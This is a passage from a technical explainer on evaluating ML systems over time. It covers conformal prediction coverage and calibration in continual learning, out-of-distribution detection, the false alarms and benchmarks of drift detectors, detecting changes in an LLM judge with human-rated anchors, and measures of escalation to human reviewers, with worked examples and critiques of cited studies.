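| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
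| MNLI (three-way inference) | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| RTE (two-way inference) | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| **Mean** | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

Shihab and colleagues emphasise the 53-point fall on MNLI after training on film reviews, when accuracy changed by only two points. But the model had not yet trained on MNLI, and its accuracy of 0.30 was no better than guessing among three answers, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. Mean accuracy also stayed within five points of its starting value while the model trained on all six tasks, so the model seems to have learned very little. This makes its stable accuracy less impressive.

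In the last column, mean set coverage ends at 0.93, higher than it began, yet the published average for this model and sequence is a 15-point loss at the end. That average covers three runs, including this one, but the reported variation between runs is only one to three points, too little to explain the difference.

MRPC is a better example of a stale threshold on a task the model had already trained on. Its set coverage was 0.99 right after that training, 0.67 after the next task and 0.99 again after the following one. Coverage near 1 is also a fault when the promised level is 90%, because the sets then contain more answers than necessary.

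### How much comes from the model and how much from the data

Set coverage can fall because the model changed, because the data changed, or both. Suppose a threshold set in January gives the January router 90% set coverage on January messages. With the same threshold, the June router reaches 82% on January messages and 77% on June messages. The loss then splits into two parts:

total loss = (90 − 82) + (82 − 77) = 8 points from the model + 5 points from the data

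Going through the other corner (the January router on June messages) could give a different split, as with the accuracy grid for the same router.

Shihab and colleagues make the same split in their proofs and put an upper limit on each part:

loss of set coverage ≤ M × L × (distance between old and new weights) + (distance between old and new data)

L limits how fast an answer's score can change as the weights change, and M limits how many cases can have scores close to the threshold. The distance between the data is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two data sources' probabilities for any single event. It is 1 for sources that never produce the same case, and the formula then rules out only a fall in set coverage of more than 100 points. M and L are also unknown in practice, so the formula is more useful for explaining the loss than for predicting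 it.

The experiments measure only the model's part, because each task's calibration and test examples come from the same source, which makes the data part zero by design. In the Pythia run, the largest change in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in set coverage, while changes in accuracy explained only 18%. The 89% is partly built in, since set coverage is itself one point on that distribution. The 18% is more informative, because it means someone who watches only accuracy will miss most of the changes in coverage.

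The data part can also be large in deployment. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) defines the coverage gap as the difference between the target and actual coverage of prediction sets, and cites earlier findings that even subtle shifts in the data can cause a sharp drop in coverage.

### One threshold per task or one for all

The remedy that Shihab and colleagues propose, calibration replay, is to keep 200 labelled examples of every task, never train on them, and use them to set a new threshold for each task after every update. They compared this with simpler methods, using Llama-3 8B on the mixed sequence:

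| Method | Labelled examples needed | Remaining loss (points) | Promise after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | None | 33.1 | None |
| One threshold from the latest task | Latest task | 12.8 | 90% on the latest task |
| New temperature for each task | Every task | 11.4 | None |
| One pooled threshold | Every task | 5.6 | 90% averaged over the tasks |
| New threshold for each task | Every task | 1.8 | 90% on each task |

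(A temperature is a number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its first choice.)

A pooled threshold can meet its overall coverage target and still fall well short of it on one task. If the correct answer is in the set for 99% of delivery messages and 81% of returns messages, and the two are equally common, the average is 90%. Pooling requires as much labelling as separate thresholds, because both use the same stored examples. Its advantage is that the system doesn't need to identify which task a new case belongs to, as it would with a separate threshold for each task.

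The coverage promised for each task is an average over all the samples of 200 examples that the company might have drawn. With any one draw, the true set coverage will typically be about two points above or below 90%. The 1.8-point gap that remains in Shihab and colleagues' experiment is therefore about what chance would produce. They also derive a limit for a single draw, but with 200 examples it allows a deviation of 9.6 points at 95% confidence.

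They also claim that calibration replay needs less than 1% of the memory of ordinary replay, which is wrong by their own numbers. Eight tasks with 10,000 training examples each make 80,000, so replaying 1% of them means storing 800 examples, while calibration replay stores 1,600. That is still few, but someone has to keep their labels up to date. Once refund disputes have moved from billing to returns, a threshold fitted to the old labels is wrong even for a model that has learned the new rule.

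Set coverage can be restored even if the model can no longer do the task. A router that had forgotten everything could reach 90% coverage by listing nearly all four teams for every message. Evaluators therefore also need the average set size, which Shihab and colleagues do not report.

In *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris (2025) use prediction set size to measure forgetting. They trained a small image classifier on five classes and then added five more, one at a time. After each addition, they fitted a pooled threshold to examples of the earlier classes and calculated the average set size on those classes. Larger sets should indicate more forgetting. They describe the relation between set size and accuracy on the old classes as strong, but at a target coverage of 90%, its strength on a scale from 0 to 1 was between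 0.21 and 0.56 on their four datasets with one typical setting. With EWC, a method for reducing forgetting, it was between 0.30 and 0.68. Their method also requires labelled examples of the old classes, from which an evaluator can calculate accuracy directly, so set size is more useful as a supplement to accuracy than as a replacement for it.

Average set coverage can also hide changes in individual cases. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) studies image classifiers whose weights stay fixed while their list of labels grows. Its method scores each class against the list that existed when the class was added, which guarantees that decisions about old classes stay the same.

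### Calibration error

Earlier work on continual learning measured confidence with the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's number of cases. Suppose the router gets 51 of 60 messages (85%) right in a bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and 26 of 40 (65%) right in a bin with an average confidence of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

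This router is right on 77 of 100 messages. If it gave every message a confidence of 0.77, its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

In 2024, Li, Piccoli and colleagues, in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, described their work as the first comprehensive study of calibration in continual learning. They tested image classifiers on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and satellite images, and a network that predicts actions in Atari games. For the photographs, the classifiers learned 100 classes in ten steps:

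| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 64% | 15% |
| Replay | 40% | 38% |
| DER++ (replay that also preserves old outputs) | 35% | 36% |
| No protection against forgetting | 8% | 72% |

The results show that replay alone leaves confidence far too high. Accuracy and calibration deteriorated together, so there is no evidence here that calibration deteriorates first.

The proposed remedy, Replayed Calibration, corrects confidence after each step using a pooled store of old validation examples. With DER++ and a correction that learns a small extra layer, it reduced the ECE on the photographs from 37% to 9%. In a few cases it made calibration slightly worse, such as a rise in ECE from 1.25% to 1.43% on the digits, although Li, Piccoli and colleagues write that it always improves calibration.

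A lower ECE can also come with lower accuracy. With ordinary replay, a learned temperature lowered the ECE on the photographs from 38% to 24%, but accuracy fell from 40% to 23%. Adding the store lowered both to 15%. A temperature cannot change a finished model's top predictions, but the researchers left it in place during the next round of training, where it can affect what the model learns.

Later work no longer applies a single correction to everything. *DATS* (2025) finds that one shared temperature can worsen calibration on some tasks, and it adjusts the temperature according to how close the old classes are to the current ones. *MT-CC* (2026) also recalibrates after every task, with temperatures for several groups.

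Language models can also state their confidence in words, and fine-tuning can affect these statements. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and evaluated the ratings with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). In one case, the score worsened by 14.7 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 9.1 points after the paper's gentler method. Wrong answers also raise the Brier score, so these figures don't separate overconfidence from lost knowledge.

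### Recognising unfamiliar inputs after each update

Confidence should also be low for inputs that belong to none of the known classes, and each update changes which classes are known. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, tested this by dividing 100 classes of photographs into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. After each task, they treated the classes not yet taught as unfamiliar. They combined 15 continual-learning methods with 14 detectors, then repeated this for six of the methods with each of three kinds of special training, for 462 combinations in all.

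AUROC here is the probability that a familiar image gets a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. With ten tasks and the highest class probability as the confidence score, the results for the main methods were as follows. (The AUROCs are calculated from published values and changes.)

| Method | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data so far | 76% | 0.745 |
| BiC | 62% | 0.647 |
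| DynamicER | 60% | 0.583 |
| iCaRL | 58% | 0.628 |
| ER-ACE | 57% | 0.655 |
| Replay | 54% | 0.648 |
| LwF | 46% | 0.613 |

DynamicER was 14 points more accurate than LwF but worse at recognising unfamiliar images, so measuring accuracy can't replace this test. All six continual learners also did much worse than the model retrained on everything. One likely reason is that a half-forgotten class gets low confidence and so looks unfamiliar.

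Simple detectors that use only the model's current outputs were the most reliable. More complex ones, such as the Mahalanobis detector, compare the model's internal representation of an image with a stored average for each known class. Gupta and colleagues calculated each average only when the model learned the class, so the averages become outdated, just as a threshold does. Even so, the Mahalanobis detector worked better with iCaRL, which also classifies images by comparing them with class averages, than with full retraining.

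Showing the model 300,000 unrelated images during training raised replay's AUROC from 0.648 to 0.717 with almost no loss of accuracy. With iCaRL, the same training lowered accuracy by 33 points and AUROC to 0.552.

### AURC for every task and update

A new threshold cannot repair confidence scores that no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. To find such damage, evaluators can fill the accuracy matrix with AURC values, so that A(i,j) is the AURC on task j after the system has learned task i. This is a direct extension of the two definitions and not an established benchmark measure. Suppose a language model learns to route messages about returns, then warranties, then repairs, with these invented results for accuracy and AURC:

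| | Returns | Warranties | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After learning returns** | 90% / 0.020 | | |
| **After learning warranties** | 90% / 0.045 | 88% / 0.030 | |
| **After learning repairs** | 89% / 0.095 | 88% / 0.032 | 91% / 0.018 |

The model has forgotten almost nothing as measured by accuracy, with a backward transfer of −0.5 points. But its AURC on returns has risen from 0.020 to 0.095, close to the 0.110 that random confidence scores would give. The one-point drop in accuracy explains only about 0.0025 of the increase. Normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, has risen from 0.16 to 0.86. The company can no longer use confidence to decide which returns messages to escalate, at any threshold.

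The average change from the diagonal to the bottom row is (0.075 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.0385. This is the AURC version of backward transfer, except that a positive value means a loss. The returns task accounts for nearly all of the increase.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, report something close to such a matrix. They followed ten detectors of malicious Android apps through 30 months of updates and judged their confidence rankings by excess AURC. At each of four labelling budgets, the method with the highest F1 (a score that balances missed malware against false alarms) did not have the best confidence ranking. But they tested each version only on the new month's apps, so their results don't show whether updates made a detector's confidence less reliable on older apps.

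There is also direct evidence that fine-tuning changes rankings, but only for single rounds of fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores with six language models on translation, question answering and mathematics. After fine-tuning, the ranking was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. This even split may be misleading. For one model's translations, the published values are 0.209 for a score based on probability and −0.208 for one based on entropy, which is high when a model is unsure. Other pairs also have nearly equal values with opposite signs, as they would if the researchers had not reversed the entropy scores before counting. The evidence that the changes are large is therefore stronger than the evidence for their direction.

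Evaluators have to calculate each cell separately because the AURC of pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of separate AURCs when the predictions come from models with different temperatures (*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, 2026). They could add a column for unfamiliar inputs by mixing these into the test and counting them as errors, much as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) proposes for classifiers that do not change.

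Each cell also needs the coverage and selective risk at the threshold in use, to show whether that threshold is stale. None of this requires more test runs than the accuracy matrix, because evaluators only have to save the model's confidence with each answer.

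## Measuring false drift alarms: a thirty-day monitoring study and benchmarks for detectors

Companies often respond to a drift alarm by labelling new messages, retraining the router and setting a new threshold, all of which take work. The alarm comes from a detector, a program that signals when recent data differs from earlier data by more than a set limit. If no drift has occurred, the alarm is false. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, warns that engineers who get too many alarms start to ignore the detector or switch it off.

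### Monitoring errors or inputs

Some detectors monitor the model's errors, so they need a label for each case soon after the model has decided it. DDM (Drift Detection Method) calculates the error rate p since monitoring began and the standard error s of that rate. It stores the values from the moment when p + s was lowest, called p_min and s_min, and signals drift when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

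If the router's error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 400 messages, DDM needs about 180 more messages to signal drift. If the jump comes after 10,000 messages, DDM needs about 640 more, because the long record of good results dilutes the new errors.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results, splits it into an older and a newer part at many points, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks after a change.

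The Page-Hinkley test adds up how much worse each result is than the running average, minus a small tolerance. It signals drift when this sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting decline accumulates. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a commercial site that applies the test to language models' daily coding scores, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting drop of 0.05 adds 0.04 a day and triggers the alarm on the eighth day. With only ten days of history, the alarm takes about sixteen days because the running average falls along with the scores.

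Labels often arrive late or not at all, so other detectors compare only the old and new inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test examines one feature at a time, such as customer age. If 30% of customers in the old data are under 30 but only 18% are in the new data, the two distributions are 12 percentage points apart at age 30. The KS statistic is the largest such gap across all values of the feature.

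Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows of data. It checks whether rows from the same sample are more similar to each other, on average, than to rows from the other sample. To estimate how large a difference chance alone produces, the detector pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD for each split. A classifier test trains a model to tell old rows from new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart, so there is no sign of drift.

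Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, say that practitioners favour input detectors because immediate labels can be expensive or impossible to get. But these detectors miss changes that affect only the labels, like the refund decision. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested an input detector called ABCD(X). It was nearly perfect when the features suddenly changed places, but scored zero when one class received a different label.

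### Thirty tests a month

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of days without drift. Over 30 independent daily tests, the expected number of false alarms is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Testing several features makes false alarms more common. With 14 independent features, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%, so the company would get false alarms on about 15 days a month.

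The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 14 gives 0.0036 and lowers the daily chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but that still means an average of 1.5 false alarms a month. To keep the chance below 5% for the whole month, the company has to divide by all 420 tests, which gives 0.00012. At that level the detector will miss many smaller changes, and the 5% limit still covers only those 30 days.

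Anytime-valid tests avoid the need to fix the number of tests in advance. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets. The detector starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on whether the router will get each message wrong, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were still 10%. One such bet multiplies the money by 2.8 after an error and by 0.8 after a correct answer. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is

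0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the bets make no money on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. A detector that signals drift at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole life, even if someone checks it after every message. If the error rate rises to 30%, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 20 messages.

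The guarantee covers only false alarms, and detection can still be slow. At an error rate of 10%, this bet usually loses money, so after a long quiet period the detector must recover its losses before its balance can reach 20. Practical versions adjust the size of each bet based on earlier results.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on data streams in which nothing changed. A z-test at the 5% level, repeated on a rolling window after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A betting test designed to keep the false alarm rate below 10% raised a false alarm in 3% of the streams from each dataset.

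### A month in which nothing changed

Singh's July 2026 study measures false alarms from five input drift detectors. It uses Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features such as age and occupation. On each of 30 simulated days, a detector compared a random batch of this data with a fixed reference set from the same source, so every alarm was false. Singh varied the batch size from 50 to 500 rows and repeated each run with five random seeds.

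To measure detection, Singh then raised the ages in the data gradually over ten days, by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years in total. The detection rate is the share of these ten days on which the detector signalled drift.

Three of the detectors were KS, MMD and a classifier test that signalled drift at an AUROC of 0.6 or more. The fourth was LSDD (least-squares density difference), which estimates the squared difference between the two distributions. The fifth was the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in banking. PSI sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up, over all bins,

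(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

It signals drift above 0.2. The detection results appear to come from batches of 200 rows, since the false-alarm counts published with them mostly match that size.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Detection rate, 5-year shift | Detection rate, 20-year shift | Delay, 20-year shift |
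|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 days |
| Classifier test | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 days |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 days |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 days |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | None |

MMD had one of the best false-alarm results, but it missed the drift on all 200 drift days in the experiment. A test at the 5% level would signal drift on about ten of those days by chance. Singh attributes the misses to the default settings for measuring similarity between rows. LSDD also compares whole rows and did detect the shift, so looking at all 14 features at once does not by itself explain MMD's failure.

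PSI has the opposite problem with small batches. Even without drift, a small batch never matches the reference shares exactly, and PSI adds up the mismatches. Its expected value from chance alone is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 rows, just below the threshold, and 0.018 for 500 rows. For 100 rows it is only 0.09, yet PSI still raised alarms on 29 of 30 days, so something else must have contributed, perhaps rare values that were missing from many batches.

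KS had the best balance, but its false-alarm counts are suspiciously low. Across all batch sizes and seeds, the experiment ran each detector on 1,500 days without drift, so a test at the 5% level should raise about 75 false alarms. KS raised 11, MMD 9 and LSDD 17.

Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the published counts with and without it are identical for every batch size. The study gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. Using a corrected level in both sets of runs would explain the identical counts and the low number of alarms. Singh also says that the correction made detection worse, but the published detection rates cover only the uncorrected tests.

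The evidence about PSI in small batches and about MMD is still useful, because those effects are too large for a slightly wrong threshold to explain. But it doesn't show how often these detectors would raise false alarms in a real company, since Singh drew each batch at random, while real data change with weekends, holidays and software releases.

### How the allowed delay changes the score

An alarm five days after a drift is probably a response to it, while an alarm fifty days later may be a coincidence. Evaluators therefore choose a detection window, the period after a drift in which an alarm counts as detecting it. They then calculate:

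- **Missed-detection rate (MDR):** the share of drifts with no alarm in their window.
- **Mean time to detection (MTD):** the average delay between a drift and the first alarm in its window, leaving out missed drifts.
- **Mean time between false alarms (MTFA):** the average gap between one false alarm and the next.
- **Mean time ratio (MTR):** MTFA / MTD × (1 − MDR), so a higher value is better.

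Suppose drifts occur on days 30 and 70 of a 100-day stream, and a detector raises alarms on days 10, 34, 42, 82 and 94. Scoring the same five alarms with two different windows gives:

| | Allowed delay of 5 days | Allowed delay of 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Detections** | Day 34 | Days 34 and 82 |
| **Repeated alarms** | None | Day 42 |
| **False alarms** | Days 10, 42, 82 and 94 | Days 10 and 94 |
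| **MDR** | 50% | 0% |
| **MTD** | 4 days | 8 days |
| **MTFA** | 28 days | 84 days |
| **MTR** | 3.5 | 10.5 |

The longer window triples the MTR, although the detector's alarms are unchanged, because the alarm on day 42 now counts as a harmless repetition instead of a false alarm. With an allowed delay of 25 days, only the alarm on day 10 is false. MTFA and MTR are then undefined, because measuring the time between false alarms requires at least two of them. Both measures can therefore be undefined for the detectors with the fewest false alarms.

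Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, point out that each of the simpler measures is easy to optimise by itself. A detector can avoid missing any drift by signalling at every step, or avoid false alarms by never signalling. They also warn that MTR can vary greatly between datasets because it doesn't adjust for their different time scales.

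A detector can have a high MTR and still miss most drifts. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested three detectors on an artificial stream with gradual drifts, using the errors of naive Bayes, a simple classifier. DDM missed about 70% of the drifts and took almost 2,700 observations to detect the others. It still had the highest MTR, 29.6, because its false alarms were on average 238,000 observations apart. When the errors came from a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a stream, DDM's MTR dropped to 1.1, the lowest of the three.

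"False alarm rate" also has several meanings. For the invented detector with a 15-day window, it would be:

| Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iovine and colleagues | False alarms / all alarms except repeated ones | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
| Haug and colleagues | False alarms / all alarms | 2 / 5 = 0.40 |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | False alarms per unit of time | 2 per 100 days |

Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, uses another version, the inverse of MTFA, which is 1/84 per day here. The paper also includes two measures that need no window. In this example, the average distance from each alarm to the nearest drift is 14.4 days, and the average distance from each drift to the nearest alarm is 8 days. Neither measure is enough alone; for example, a detector that signals drift every day has an average distance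 of zero from each drift to the nearest alarm.

### Two attempts at a standard

Real datasets rarely include the dates when drift occurred, and artificial datasets are often too simple. The June 2026 framework by Cerqueira and colleagues inserts known drifts into seven real datasets. It first shuffles each dataset to remove any existing drift, then changes the data from a random point onwards. It applies four kinds of change, each either abruptly or gradually, with 50 trials for each combination.

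The detection window starts when the drift begins and ends a fixed number of observations after the drift is complete. Several alarms in one window can count as a single detected episode. Cerqueira and colleagues also choose each detector's settings using six datasets and test the detector on the seventh, so that no detector is tuned on the data used to test it.

The main score is F1, which balances precision (the share of alarms that fall in a window) against recall (the share of drifts detected). For abrupt drifts, some of the 14 detectors had these average F1 scores:

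| Detector | High values of one feature disappear | Features change places | One class becomes rarer | One class gets another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ABCD(X), inputs only | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

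SEED and STEPD, which both monitor errors, were the most consistent detectors. SEED compares blocks of results within a window, and STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy. Most of their scores are still low, so a company that installs one of them should expect many missed drifts or false alarms.

GMA, which uses a moving average of the errors, detected 97% to 100% of drifts, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms fell in a window. Based on the published lengths, the windows for abrupt drifts cover an average of about 5.5% of each dataset, so alarms at random times would have a precision of about 5.5%. GMA's near-perfect recall therefore mostly reflects how often it signals drift.

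The window also affects the comparison between abrupt and gradual drifts, because it is twice as long for gradual ones to include the transition. RDDM, a variant of DDM, detected at most 33% of abrupt drifts and at least 99% of gradual ones, but its precision for gradual drifts was 7% to 8%, lower than the 11% or so that random alarms would have reached. F1 scores, which take precision into account, were mostly lower for gradual drifts than for abrupt ones.

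The framework that Iovine and colleagues published in November 2026 focuses on the model whose errors the detectors monitor. They argue that this model is a measuring instrument, so a benchmark should first hold it constant. Their deliberately simple model divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common class among the last W observations in the same cell. After an abrupt drift, W new observations replace everything the model learned before, so the framework also uses W as the allowed delay.

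They score detectors with

M1 = share of drifts detected × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − MTD / allowed delay)

and set M1 to zero if a detector finds no drifts, which deals with quiet detectors like Singh's MMD. Repeated alarms don't count as false. But M1 still depends on the window. For the invented detector, it is 0.02 with an allowed delay of 5 days and 0.23 with 15. Iovine and colleagues report how much M1 varies across nine versions of the model as a measure of stability. Changing W also changes the allowed delay, so some of this variation comes from the scoring rule.

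They tested ten detectors on 16 datasets with default settings, and none was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked first for detecting drifts but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. As in the June framework, gradual drifts were generally harder to detect.

The two studies differ on how much the monitored model matters. Cerqueira and colleagues say that the ranking of detectors stays largely the same across five classifiers, and this is roughly true of SEED and STEPD. But in the same test, Page-Hinkley's F1 was 0 with two classifiers and 0.78 with a third, which supports Iovine and colleagues' concern. Someone choosing a detector should test it with the classifier it will monitor.

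Neither framework reliably predicts false alarms at a particular company. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling removes time-based patterns, such as seasonal ones. A detector that performs well on shuffled data may still raise an alarm every January when returns surge.

### Why accuracy is a poor test of detectors

When researchers don't know when drifts occurred, they often retrain a model after every alarm and judge the detector by the model's accuracy. Komorniczak's May 2026 study tested this shortcut with a "detector" that signals drift at random. The main experiment used five kinds of classifier and 500 artificial streams, each with 3 to 25 abrupt drifts. Each classifier learned from the first batch of data and changed only when an alarm triggered a rebuild.

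Higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed drifts, as expected, but also with more frequent false alarms and a greater average distance between alarms and drifts. A missed drift leaves an outdated classifier in place, while an unnecessary rebuild often does little damage, so ranking detectors by accuracy tends to favour those that signal drift too often. Komorniczak cites a 2017 study by Bifet in which rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals, without any detector, gave better accuracy than every detector tested.

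Unnecessary rebuilds still use the company's labels and computing time, and they can cause forgetting. The correlations in the study were modest, and a random detector's results are weak evidence of how accuracy would rank good detectors. But those results show that a detector can score higher on accuracy by raising alarms that contain no information about drift.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a detector when drift hardly affects the classifier. Komorniczak repeated the experiment with seven synthetic data generators. With two of them, Sine and AGRAWAL, the drifts hardly changed accuracy, and the correlation between accuracy and the detection measures almost vanished. A detector could find every one of those drifts and barely change the classifier's accuracy.

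An alarm about harmless drift is not a false alarm, because the drift is real. When customers switch to shorter messages that the router sorts just as well, an alarm about message length is correct. A stricter threshold can suppress false alarms, but more data make a detector more likely to flag a real change, however trivial. When the reference sample is much larger than the batch, a KS test at the 5% level detects a gap of about 10 percentage points in a batch of 200 messages and a gap of 1.4 points in a batch of 10,000.

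Harmless drift can also recur on a schedule. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues use a dataset of airline flights in which weekend flights differ from weekday ones, and count the change on Friday as a drift. This is useful for a benchmark with few known drifts in real data. But an airline's staff would soon tire of an alarm every Friday, and could avoid it by comparing each Friday with earlier Fridays.

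The two frameworks treat harmless drift differently. Cerqueira and colleagues count any inserted change as a drift to detect, so they record a missed detection when an error detector raises no alarm because the error rate hasn't changed. Iovine and colleagues consider only drops in performance worth an alarm. A company can tell harmless drift from harmful drift by checking accuracy on newly labelled messages before it decides how to respond to an alarm.

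### When the judge changes

A company that uses a language model through a provider may not know when the model changes, because the provider can release a new version under the same name. AI Stupid Level re-tests 25 models on fixed tasks and runs three Page-Hinkley detectors for each model, one each for coding, reasoning and tool use. On 8 November 2026, none of these 75 detectors had signalled drift.

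The models may all have been stable, or the detectors may not have been sensitive enough. The site set the thresholds so that ordinary fluctuations in past scores would not trigger an alarm. It also runs a faster check every hour, which it tested by inserting sudden drops from 100 to 50 points into old records. The check detected all 22 drops, with a median delay of four hours, but a sudden drop this large is much easier to detect than a slow decline.

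Hourly checks on 25 models add up to 18,000 tests a month. If they were independent, a significance level of 1% could produce up to 180 false alarms. The site therefore also requires a drop of at least 12 points.

AI Stupid Level grades coding answers by running tests on the code. Many other products, such as chat assistants and summarisers, have no such check, so companies often use a second language model to score the answers. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the scoring model has become stricter. Li proposes a way to find out which, similar to testing the June router on January's messages.

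The company has people rate a fixed set of answers, called anchors, before monitoring begins. The judge then scores the anchors repeatedly, mixed in with new answers from the product. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. One betting test, the anchor detector, monitors this gap, and another, the product detector, monitors the product's scores for a decline. If only the product detector signals drift, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor detector signals drift first, or soon enough after the product detector, the verdict is that the judge changed.

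Li tested this on ratings of assistant responses (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR). Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and mostly gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors, one scored after every five new items, the method identified the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with a typical delay of about 500 items. With 50 anchors, one scored after every 20 new items, it identified the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

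Li also gave the anchor scores to a Page-Hinkley detector, with a threshold set on 60 drift-free streams to limit false alarms to 10%. It detected the same change of judge in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

The method never attributed the more generous judge's scores to the product, but the method had little opportunity to make this mistake because the product detector responds only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt is a better test because it lowers the scores. If the product detector then signals drift long before the anchor detector does, the company will look for a fault in the product.

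A guard window reduces these errors by giving the anchor alarm extra time to arrive. On HelpSteer2, the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more, these errors fell from 5 to 0. A longer window also delays the response to a real fault in the product.

In half of these runs, the product had also become worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict because the scores are unreliable until someone deals with the judge. Seven of the ten remaining errors on HelpSteer2 were runs of this kind, in which the product really had changed. A "judge" verdict therefore does not mean that the company's product is fine.

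The human ratings can also become outdated. If the company changes what it counts as a good answer and updates the judge to match, the gap between the judge's scores and the old ratings will grow and set off an alarm, even though the judge now applies the right standard. Someone then has to rate the anchors again, just as the company had to relabel its old refund messages.

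## Measuring escalation: the Drift2Act experiments and referral to human reviewers

The invented company's employees spend time every month on the 2,000 messages that the router escalates. To find out whether that time is well spent, the company has to count the mistakes in all 10,000 messages, including the 8,000 that no employee reads.

### Five measures of escalation

Suppose the router misroutes 240 of the 8,000 accepted messages, as before, and would have misrouted 700 of the 2,000 escalated ones. Employees misroute 100 of those 2,000. A misrouted message costs 10 units and a review costs 1.

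| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that go to a reviewer | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Share of the model's errors that go to a reviewer | 700 / 940 | 74% |
| Share of escalations that were needed | 700 / 2,000 | 35% |
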